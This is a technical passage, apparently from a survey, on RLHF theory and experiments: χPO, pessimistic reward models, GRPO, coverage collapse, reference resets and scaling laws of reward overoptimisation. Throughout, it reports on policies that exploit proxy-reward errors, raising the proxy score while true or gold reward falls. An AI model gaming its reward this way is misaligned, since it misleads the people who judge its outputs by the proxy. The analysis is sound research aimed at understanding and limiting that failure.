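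In the earlier example of a model with rare bad outputs, the KL optimum raises their share from 1% to 60%. With both the KL and chi-squared penalties and the same β, the share rises only to 4.4%, and the true reward falls to −0.044 instead of −0.60. The chi-squared penalty limits the harm caused by the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The theorem assumes that the comparisons are between independent samples from the reference policy and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. It makes two further assumptions about the model being trained:

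- *Realisability.* The model can represent the exact optimum for the true reward under the combined penalty, at the chosen β.
- *Bounded implicit rewards.* For every policy the model can represent, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

Let |Π| be the number of policies the model can represent, and let δ be the allowed probability of failure. The exact minimiser of the χPO loss then satisfies, for every comparator policy at once and up to a constant factor,

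comparator's true reward − learned policy's true reward ≤ s√C + βC + s²/β,

where s = V e^(2R) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) and C is the comparator's coefficient. Choosing β in proportion to s/√C for a particular comparator reduces the bound to the order of s√C. These are plain true rewards, with no penalty subtracted.

As in the DPO proof of Song and colleagues, the learned policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so it can do worse than the comparator only if that reward is too low for the comparator or too high for the learned policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, and let C and C′ be the coverage coefficients of the comparator and the learned policy. The first error adds roughly ε√C + βC to the bound, and the second adds roughly ε√C′ − βC′. The second term is at most ε²/(4β) for any C′, so the bound doesn't depend on the learned policy's coverage. A KL penalty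 does not provide the same cancellation, because the KL can be much smaller than √C′. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability e^(−10), √C′ is 148 but the KL is 10.

As with DPO, the argument also covers a checkpoint whose implicit reward is accurate enough. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version with a separate reward model. Its bound does not depend on V, but adds a term for how far the policy's penalised score falls below the best one. The bound therefore allows for incomplete training, but the trainer cannot calculate this shortfall exactly because the best score is unknown.

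### From "slightly worse" to "better"

The reference policy has C = 1, so the learned policy is guaranteed to be at most about s worse than it. For example, if the hidden constant is 1, R = 1, V = 2, log(|Π|/δ) = 100 and n is one million, then s is 2 × 7.39 × √(100/1,000,000), or about 0.15. With the same values, the learned policy is at most about 0.47 worse than a comparator with C = 10.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is correct 10% of the time on every prompt. A policy that is always correct has C = 10 and beats the reference by 0.9. Subtracting the error of 0.47 leaves a guaranteed improvement of 0.43. If the reference is correct only 1% of the time, the always-correct policy has C = 100. The error is then 1.48, which is larger than any possible gain.

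More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a comparator with coefficient C can beat the reference by at most σ√(C − 1), where σ² is the variance of the true reward across the reference's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The error is s√C, so the theorem can prove a strict improvement only if s is smaller than σ. In the example, σ is 0.30 when the reference is correct 10% of the time and 0.10 when it is correct 1% of the time. If s = 0.15, the theorem cannot prove an improvement in the second case, whichever comparator is used.

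### Why the bound is too loose for real models

The illustrative numbers understate the error bound. A more detailed version of the theorem in the paper's appendix gives a constant of 68, which raises the bound at C = 1 from 0.15 to 10, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.15 again would take 4.6 billion comparisons.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on the assumed reward range, R. With R = 1, people choose the best response over the worst at most 73% of the time. Raising that limit to 95% requires R = 3. If V = 2R, reaching the same accuracy then takes about 27,000 times as many comparisons as with R = 1.

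A log class size of 100 is also very small for a neural network. Counting every setting of a billion 16-bit weights gives a log class size of about 11 billion. Even with a constant of 1, reaching an error of 0.15 would then take 110 trillion comparisons. Counting every setting probably greatly overstates the effective size of the class, but the theorem does not give a better estimate for a particular model.

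Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, good coverage of one desirable policy is not enough for any method to guarantee a small error. They construct two preference models that no algorithm can reliably distinguish, however large the dataset, and every algorithm has a substantial error on at least one of them.

β is also hard to choose, because the best value depends on how well the data cover the comparator, which the trainer does not know in advance. Setting β in proportion to s avoids this, but the error then grows with C instead of √C. In the illustration, it would be 1.5 instead of 0.47 at C = 10. If β is too small, the guarantee fails even against the reference. At β = 0.005, the s²/β term alone is 4.4. ATAC's guarantee is less sensitive to its λ. Huang and colleagues prove that for policies built from a bounded reward model, some β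 achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, but they say it is unclear how to find that β from data.

### Results on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation dataset. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 92,900 comparisons and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries of 512 posts against those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates for the final checkpoints, with standard errors over three random seeds.

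| Method | β | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | 0.05 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 48.0 ± 1.6% |
| DPO | 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| χPO | 0.005 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 51.6 ± 0.8% |
| DPO | 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9% | 3.4 ± 1.5% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At β = 0.005, DPO collapses while χPO stays near 51%. At β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO, the two methods are about equal after one epoch, and both have declined by the fourth. The chi-squared penalty therefore makes training much more robust to a small β, but it does not prevent overoptimisation.

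These results do not test the theorem closely. The values of β are far below the theoretical recommendation. With the illustrative constants and 92,900 comparisons, s is about 0.48, so β should be about 0.5 when the reference is the comparator. Huang and colleagues also generalised the link function to z^α + γ log z for stability and chose α and γ by a small grid search, while DPO has no equivalent parameters to tune. Their listed settings appear to use α = 1/4 for five of the six χPO results, which gives a weaker penalty than Theorem 3.1's. They say similar guarantees hold for this weaker penalty, with a slower rate.

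The table also omits the reference policy's win rate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* includes this baseline in a separate test with its own implementation of χPO and a different judge. On TL;DR, the reference won 25.6% of comparisons with human summaries, DPO 38.8% and χPO 39.2%. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the reference scored 89.6%, DPO 95.0% and χPO 92.8%. Both methods beat the reference on both tasks, but χPO had no consistent advantage over DPO.

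### Making the reward model pessimistic

The same paper proposes pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which puts the pessimism in the reward model instead of the policy's penalty. PET starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, it draws up to 128 responses from the base model and selects the one with the highest score. It then trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while still predicting the recorded choices. High scores that those choices do not support fall the most.

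Policies were then trained with PPO against both reward models. The table gives win rates on TL;DR, with the KL from the reference in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model scored far below the reference policy's 25.6%, while the policy trained on the pessimistic reward model scored well above it. A policy can therefore move far from the reference and still improve on it. But PET's best result is only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so the experiment shows that pessimism can replace the penalty, not that it produces much better policies.

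PET's theorem covers rejection sampling with the exact solution to its training problem, so it does not apply to the PPO policies. The theorem may also need an assumption it does not state, that the set of reward functions is convex (any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set). Standard pessimism finds the worst reward function for each policy and then picks the best policy. PET reverses the order and picks the reward function under which the best policy gains least. Huang and colleagues show that this reversal can break the guarantee for a related method, DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning loss, when the set is not convex. Neural network reward functions do not generally form a convex set.

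Another approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the pessimistic score −β log(average of e^(−r/β)), where the average is over the plausible rewards r for a response. If two models score a response 0.9 and 0.1, the pessimistic score is 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.17 at β = 0.1. Two common ways of combining reward models, taking the mean and taking the minimum, are the limits of this formula for large and small β. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when selecting the best of several sampled responses, and proves a result for a simplified setting.

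### Faster rates when the penalty counts

The error bound in Theorem 3.1 shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many comparisons. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove a rate of 1/n, which requires only ten times as many. They measure error in the penalised objective, J, instead of true reward alone. Even so, if a policy's J is within ε of the best, its true reward is at most ε below the reference's, and it is strictly higher than the reference's if the best J exceeds the reference's J by more than ε.

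With the KL penalty, the method uses explicit pessimism, subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the reward, and needs data that cover the optimal policy. With a chi-squared penalty, it needs no explicit pessimism and the rate has no coverage factor. The chi-squared penalty curves more sharply, which limits how far a reward error can move the policy. However, the penalty is also large for policies far from the reference, so a near-optimal value of the penalised objective J does not imply a near-optimal true reward.

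Other work extends these results. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the faster rate when the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adapts the chi-squared analysis to data that include ratings as well as choices, and some of its guarantees require the data to cover only one good policy.

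The faster rate requires a strong enough penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for a finite table of S prompts and A responses, where C is now the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when it is below. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses each, C = 10 and n = 1 million observed rewards, the threshold is about 0.32. The error is 0.2 at β = 0.5 and about 0.32 for any β below the threshold, where no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

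Pessimism can also greatly reduce the data needed. Wu and colleagues showed that RLHF can reach the faster rate without pessimism, but with a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, find a similar factor in tasks with several steps. For five steps and β = 1, it is e³⁰, or about 10¹³, and adding pessimism removes it from their bound. Their method and the one that Ji, Di and colleagues analyse both measure uncertainty by counting how often each action appears in each situation. In open-ended text, almost every prompt and response is new, so nearly all those counts would be zero or one.

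## How policy-gradient training can lose the best responses before it converges

The guarantees for fixed data apply to policies that nearly maximise their objective. Policy-gradient training can take an extremely long time to produce such a policy, even when the reward is exactly right. During training, the policy may almost stop producing the best responses, which leaves it little to learn from. Resetting the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy avoids this in theory, but removes a limit on how far the policy can drift from the data used to learn the reward.

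### A fixed point above the reference

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, the current policy generates a group of responses. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 10% of responses are right, a right answer has an advantage of 3 and a wrong one −0.33. If 90% are right, the advantages are 0.33 and −3.

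Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a simplified version without clipping. Each round finds the exact maximiser of the average advantage minus β times the KL from the original reference. With only two possible rewards, the result depends on a single number per prompt, the probability p of a right answer. Writing the odds as p/(1−p),

odds after round n = reference odds × exp(1/(β√(p(1−p) + c))),

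where p is the success probability after round n−1 and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each round therefore gives the ordinary RLHF optimum with a penalty of β√(p(1−p) + c). This penalty is weakest when the previous policy was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

A fixed point p* is a success probability that the next round leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that on any prompt where the reference's success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, every fixed point is above that rate, because the exponential factor is always greater than 1. For the same reason, every exact round beats the reference on these prompts, whether or not the sequence converges.

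However, one round can be much worse than the round before. The table applies the recursion to two prompts, with c = 0.00001. The second prompt uses settings for which Mroueh reports divergence.

| Round | Reference 20%, β = 2 | Reference 0.1%, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 46.6% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 40.9% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 40.9% | 0.18% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 10.3% |

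The first prompt settles after a small overshoot. The second keeps swinging, because a low success rate weakens the penalty and produces a large jump, after which the stronger penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. For the sequence to converge, it is enough that it starts close to a fixed point and that, ignoring c,

β > |2p* − 1| / (2√(p*(1 − p*))).

The threshold is 0.19 for the first prompt. For the second, p* is 0.86% and the threshold is 5.3, so β = 5 is slightly too low. There may also be several fixed points, often including one at or very near 100%, and the theorem does not determine which one a distant starting point leads to.

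Real training only approximates each round. Mroueh accounts for this by assuming that the total variation distance between the trained and exact policies grows by at most δₙ in round n, and that these errors add up to a finite total δ* over the entire run. If the exact sequence converges, the trained policy's success rate ends within 2δ* of p*. For the first prompt, this guarantees an improvement on the reference only if δ* is less than about 0.10. The theorem does not show that gradient training keeps δ* that small.

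An experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths raised the average success rate from 21% to 37.5% over one epoch. The theorem also predicts an improvement, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with these results. At the experiment's β of 0.1, an exact round multiplies the reference odds by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the reference solved a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, the success rate on that prompt would rise above 99.99% in one round and stay there. Success rates on some test prompts instead oscillated during training. Since the exact recursion does not oscillate at this β, incomplete optimisation or sampling noise is a more likely cause.

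Hong, An and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies*, apply Mroueh's theorem to a model that writes by filling blanked-out positions in any order. They train a policy to choose which position to fill next, and conclude that "we can always get a better policy" than the reference. But the theorem assumes that the policy can give any probability to any finished text. Their policy controls only the order, while a frozen model chooses the tokens, so the best reachable policy might be no better than the reference. The trained policy did do better in practice, improving accuracy on Sudoku by 11.2% over always filling the position where the model is most confident.

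### Coverage collapse

Mroueh's recursion assumes each round is solved exactly. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues study how many gradient steps it takes to reach such a solution. They analyze REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected reward, with or without a KL penalty. They assume exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, which rules out effects from sampling noise and shared weights.

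Their example has a single prompt. For a target gap ε between the policy's expected reward and the best possible, the responses are:

- one best response, with reward 1 and reference probability 1/6;
- one near-best response, with reward 1 − 3ε and reference probability 1/3;
- about 1/ε worthless responses, with reward 0, which share the remaining probability of 1/2.

The reference policy produces the best response once in six samples, so its response coverage is 6. Best-of-26 sampling, which draws 26 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, would find it 99% of the time.

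Gradient training does much worse because, as in the earlier three-response example, the softmax scales each response's update by its probability. At the start, with ε = 0.01, the best response's logit rises by 0.085 per unit of step size and the near-best one's by 0.16, mainly because the near-best response is twice as likely. Each worthless response has such a low probability that its logit barely moves. The worthless responses lose their probability mainly because the near-best response's logit keeps growing, and the best response also becomes less likely relative to the near-best one.

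For very small ε, small steps and no KL penalty, the equations have a simple solution:

| Worthless responses | Near-best response | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 16.7% |
| 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| 8.6% | 86.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.98% | 98.4% | 0.65% |
| 0.10% | 99.8% | 0.07% |

The expected reward rises with each row, from 0.5 to 0.999. But once worthless responses are rare, each further tenfold drop in their probability also makes the best response about ten times less likely.

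Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. Theorem 2.1 proves that the expected reward rises at every step of this phase while the probability of the best response falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)). The policy must then recover from there before it can reach the target and stay within it. Its progress is very slow because the best response's update is proportional to its tiny probability. The full theorem gives explicit constants, which produce these figures at the largest step size it allows, 0.2:

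| Target gap ε | Best response's probability falls below | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57% (no information) | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.26% | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 57 billion | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The KL penalty helps, but no value of β both prevents the collapse and lets training reach the target. If β is above about 2.2ε, even the exact optimum misses the target. If β is smaller, the penalty pulls the policy strongly towards the reference only after the best response has become extremely rare.

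This failure to converge does not make the policy worse than the reference. With ε = 0.001, the reference earns about 0.50 and a policy stuck on the near-best response earns 0.997, so a developer who only wants to beat the reference loses very little. The theorem matters more to anyone who relies on a result about the optimum, because reward can rise steadily for hours in a run that will never reach it. This can happen even if every update meets the improvement condition of the trust-region bounds.

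The loss can be larger in less extreme examples. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues gave the near-best response a reward of 0.8 and lowered the best response's initial probability to 1/16. The reward plateaued for a long time before REINFORCE first reached 0.99 at step 7,364, which is slow but far from exponentially slow. They expect coverage collapse to persist in language models but did not measure it there.

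Existing convergence proofs show why a small gradient does not establish convergence. They bound the remaining gap by a constant times the size of the gradient times the largest ratio π*(y)/π(y), where π* is an optimal policy and π is the current one. A small gradient means the policy is nearly optimal if that ratio is 10, but if it is 10 billion, the bound still allows a large gap.

### Which rewards allow it

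Coverage collapse on a single prompt requires at least three levels of reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, every right answer is a best response, so the expected reward equals the probability of a best response, and one cannot rise while the other falls. Learned reward models usually give graded scores, so RLHF is more exposed to this failure than training on automatically checked maths answers.

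Even with right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward can rise while the success rate on some prompts collapses. Suppose two prompts each have a success rate of 50%, and an update to shared weights changes the rates to 99% and 5%. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the expected number of samples needed to get a right answer, averaged over the two prompts, rises from 2 to about 10.5.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not prevent the single-prompt collapse either. With exact on-policy gradients and no KL penalty, it changes the length of each update but not its direction, so with small enough steps the policy passes through the same sequence of distributions as under REINFORCE, only faster. When the trainer estimates gradients from samples, a response with a probability of one in a million will rarely appear in a batch, and rescaling the rewards of the other responses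 gives no information about its reward.

### Moving the reference

Huang and colleagues analyse a fix that replaces the reference with the latest policy at regular intervals. They call the general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). Each round maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy at the start of that round. Because the penalty no longer ties the final policy to the original model, it can be strong, which keeps each round's problem easy.

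As noted earlier, t exact rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/t. That policy's expected reward is below the best possible by at most

β × log(C)/t,

where C is the reference's response coverage. (Huang and colleagues write this as log(C)/(ηt), with η = 1/β.) With C = 6 and β = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 after 18 rounds. It depends only on the logarithm of C, so a reference that produces a best response once in 600 samples needs 64 rounds instead of 18.

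In the example with ε = 0.01, the best response's share rises from 16.7% to 24.7% after one exact round, 36.5% after five and 46.2% after 18. The actual gap is only 0.016 after 18 rounds and falls below 0.01 after 47. Resets change the policies that exact optimisation passes through, but not the one it ends at. With resets, every policy along the way is a tilt of the original, and tilting never makes a top-scoring response less likely.

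Theorem 3.1 extends the result to approximate solutions. If the policy after each of T rounds has a KL of at most

1/(64 × C × T² × log(eT))

from that round's exact optimum, the final gap is at most β × log(2C)/T. With C = 6 and β = 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 25 rounds, each solved to within a KL of about one millionth. The tolerance for 25 rounds is stricter than the tolerance for fewer, so the theorem also bounds the gap after each earlier round. In the example, the reference's gap is 0.51, and the bound drops below that from the fifth round on. The theorem does not cover the checkpoints that gradient training passes through within a round.

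The theorem guarantees less for individual prompts. Over 25 rounds, it guarantees for at least 76% of prompts that the policy always produces best responses at least half as often as the original reference did. The policy could lose the best responses to the remaining prompts without violating the theorem.

### From the scheme to actual algorithms

To count gradient steps, Huang and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, assume a linear softmax policy. They also assume that the reward is linear in the policy's fixed features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network, and fixed features are unlikely to capture the reward exactly.

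Under this assumption, a version of PPO with resets and no clipping reaches a gap of ε in a number of steps that grows as C × B³/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the size of the features and reward weights. Halving the gap takes about eight times as many steps, whereas with a fixed reference the increase is exponential. The proof works because the strong penalty keeps probability ratios bounded throughout each round, and within those bounds the objective behaves almost as if it had a single peak.

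Clipping has a separate role in this analysis, which is to limit how much a few responses with large probability ratios can distort an estimate from a batch. The number of samples needed then no longer depends on the ratios staying small. This result also covers other kinds of policy, but it assumes that the trainer solves each round accurately. The clipping interval is much wider than in standard PPO. With the recommended penalty, whole-response ratios can range from 0.14 to 7.4. It is an open question whether clipping could preserve coverage without a KL penalty.

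Similar guarantees hold for methods that fit the logarithm of the policy ratio to the reward with a squared-error loss, including a stylised version of the algorithm behind Kimi K1.5 and K2. This version measures the ratio against the current policy, so the reference resets automatically. Online DPO keeps the original reference. Huang and colleagues describe it as prone to the same collapse because it has the same fixed-reference optimum, but Theorem 2.1 is about REINFORCE, and training with a different loss can reach that optimum through different intermediate policies. The on-policy DPO guarantee of Kim and colleagues avoids the issue by assuming that each round minimises its loss exactly.

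Common practice only partly resembles the theory. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, a recipe for long reasoning runs, reset the reference periodically, but training recipes often take only one to four gradient steps per batch, and some omit the KL penalty. In the simulation with a near-best reward of 0.8, the reward reached 0.99 in 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and in 520 steps when it was reset every 10. Solving each round more thoroughly was slower in this case, although the theorem requires very accurate solutions.

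### Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* builds resets into a different training loss. Its starting point is that the exact optimum gives every response to a prompt the same *adjusted reward*, r − β log(π/π_ref). The method, GGPO, samples a group of responses and penalises differences between their adjusted rewards R:

loss = β log(average of e^(R/β)) − average of R.

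The loss is zero only if all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal. With β = 1 and two responses whose adjusted rewards are 1 and 0, the loss is 0.12. When the responses come from the current policy, the loss averaged over infinitely large groups equals the policy's shortfall in the KL-penalised objective. The responses may also come from an older policy, and the update does not reweight them.

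The main theorem compares the final policy with any comparator whose success probability on each prompt is at most a fixed multiple of the original policy's. Best-of-K sampling from the original policy qualifies because it succeeds at most K times as often as a single sample. A single response from the trained policy can therefore be nearly as good as the best of K responses from the original policy. For a prompt that the original policy solves 20% of the time, best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time. The guarantee then implies an improvement as long as the total error from finite data and imperfect fitting is below 0.39.

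This theorem requires right-or-wrong rewards, a policy that stays close to its reference at every token, and accurate fitting in each round, but not the linear features that Huang and colleagues use for their step counts. The effect of a given fitting error can grow with the square of the number of rounds, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a standard optimiser reaches the required accuracy. A simpler result in the same paper needs fewer token-level conditions, but it covers a random mixture of the policies from all rounds instead of the final policy.

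The theorem's settings are far from those in the experiments. The theorem requires β to be more than about twice the maximum number of tokens in a response. For 1,000 tokens, β must exceed about 2,000, so an exact round multiplies the odds of a right answer by less than about 1.0005. At that rate, raising the success rate from 20% to 90% would take over 7,000 rounds. The experiments use β = 0.01, for which an exact round would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰. They reset the reference every 160 updates over a run of 8,000 updates.

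The resets matter in practice, though not for every method. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AGRO is an earlier method that minimises the variance of the same adjusted rewards.

| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64% | 42.40% | 42.48% |
| AGRO | 41.48% | 45.07% | 43.86% |
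| GGPO | 32.96% | 46.58% | 44.96% |

Most cells come from one training seed, but GGPO's gain of 13.6 points is far larger than the variation of about 0.2 points between seeds at its default setting. GRPO gains nothing, but this does not refute the theory of resets, because the theory combines resets with a strong penalty and β = 0.01 is weak.

This experiment also shows no sign of a general loss of right answers. The untrained model solves 62.7% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 69.4% for the better of GRPO and AGRO and 73.9% for GGPO. These are averages, so training could still have lost right answers on individual problems.

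### When the reward itself gives little to learn from

Training can be slow from the first step even if the policy often produces good responses. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. When the variance is low, both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are small. The small higher derivatives keep the gradient from growing quickly, so it stays small for a long time.

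Coverage collapse can lead to the same condition. In Huang and colleagues' example, the variance of the reward is about 0.25 under the reference policy and falls to about 0.001 by the time 99.8% of responses are the near-best one. The reward becomes nearly uninformative during training, even though the reward function has not changed.

Variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can speed up training for one language model and slow it for another, because the two models produce different responses. In some of their experiments, training on a proxy reward with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward. A benchmark that only measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly would miss both effects.

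Resetting the reference does not solve this problem. At the moment of a reset, the KL penalty has zero gradient, so the update comes entirely from the reward and is as small as it would be without a penalty. Multiplying all the scores by 10 increases the variance a hundredfold but also makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward.

### Resets with a learned reward

All the convergence results in this section assume that the objective uses the reward people want to raise. That is reasonable for a maths problem with a known answer, but in RLHF the reward is a proxy, and converging faster to its maximum can be harmful.

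In the earlier example where 1% of the model's outputs are bad, exact rounds with resets and β = 1 raise that share to 2.7%, 6.9%, 16.9%, 35.5% and then 60%, and it reaches 99.6% after ten rounds. The policy's response coverage, as measured with the proxy, improves in every round because the bad responses have the highest proxy scores. The theory's protection against losing rare good responses applies equally to these rare errors.

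The KL penalty in the objective also becomes a weaker warning sign, because it measures only the distance from the current reference. That distance is at most 0.13 in each of the first five rounds, but the total KL from the original reference is 2.1. The earlier limit of e^(1/β) on how much more likely the optimum can make a response also grows to e^(T/β) after T rounds, so data from the original model cover the policy less and less well.

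Coverage collapse can accidentally keep the true reward high. Suppose the proxy ranks a worthless response first and the best response second. Plain gradient training would stay on the best response for a very long time, while a method with resets would switch to the worthless one. A learned reward therefore needs new comparisons as the policy changes. DeepSeekMath, an earlier DeepSeek model, resets its reference when it retrains the reward model. If the new training data include the current policy's responses, the new reward is at least fitted to the kind of responses the policy produces at the start of the next round.

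## What measurements of successive checkpoints show

With a learned reward, only measurement can show whether later checkpoints are better. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, so most researchers substitute scores from a large reward model or an AI judge. These scores usually rise early in training and then fall, so the best policy is often an early checkpoint rather than the converged policy that the theorems describe. But a policy past its peak can still beat the reference, and few researchers report how often such policies fail to do so.

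### The gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, so a positive score is an improvement on the reference policy by the gold model's standard.

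With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the reference, and a and b are fitted constants, the curves are

- PPO: gold score = d(a − b log d)
- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

The constants depend on the proxy. Larger proxies have a smaller b, so their gold scores peak later and higher. But the constants do not affect the shape of the curve relative to its peak, which follows from the formulas:

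| KL, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain left, PPO | Share of the peak gain left, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

On the PPO curve, a policy falls back to the reference's level only when its KL is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so this would take about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching the peak. Overoptimisation can therefore erase much of the gain long before it makes the policy worse than the reference. These figures come from extrapolating the fitted curves, and Gao and colleagues note that the PPO formula probably fails very close to the reference.

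Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the proxy's errors are systematic.

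Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL. In this setup, the penalty therefore worked like early stopping, and a policy that levelled off under a penalty had about the same gold score as an unpenalised checkpoint at the same KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### The same pattern without a reward model

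Methods such as DPO also overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss), each with seven values of β. At the end of one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

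With a weak KL penalty, win rates in most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, then fell while the KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimised almost immediately, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In the χPO experiments on the same task, there was a similar decline between the first and fourth epochs.

The usual training statistics would not have identified the best checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who wants to stop training at the peak therefore needs a separate estimate of true reward.

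Rafailov and colleagues also found that Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fits about as well as the PPO formula, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but not one specific formula. The win rates compare each model with the dataset summaries, not the reference policy, so a falling win rate does not necessarily mean that the policy has become worse than the reference.

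### Repeated rounds of feedback

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy should correct some of the proxy's errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They scored the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions, using eight random seeds for most methods.

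In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the KL passed about 200, and it became negative. Wolf and colleagues do not state that zero is the reference's score, so a negative score doesn't establish that the policy was worse than the reference. By the fourth round, the methods that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive scores even at high KL. Training the proxy on the comparisons from every round worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

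The policy that each round started from also affected the results. Policies that continued from the previous round's final checkpoint overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from an average of the previous round's initial and final weights helped, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover. So training with a better reward model doesn't reliably fix a policy that has already exploited a worse one.

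Gao and colleagues had predicted larger gains from repeated rounds. Their formula adds b × d × log k to the gold score after k rounds, which makes the peak gain proportional to k, so four rounds would quadruple it. The formula assumes that a and b stay constant and that each round covers only 1/k of the total distance d. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues do not test this prediction directly, because the policies that continued from earlier rounds went well past the peak each time.

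### How the peak depends on the amount of data

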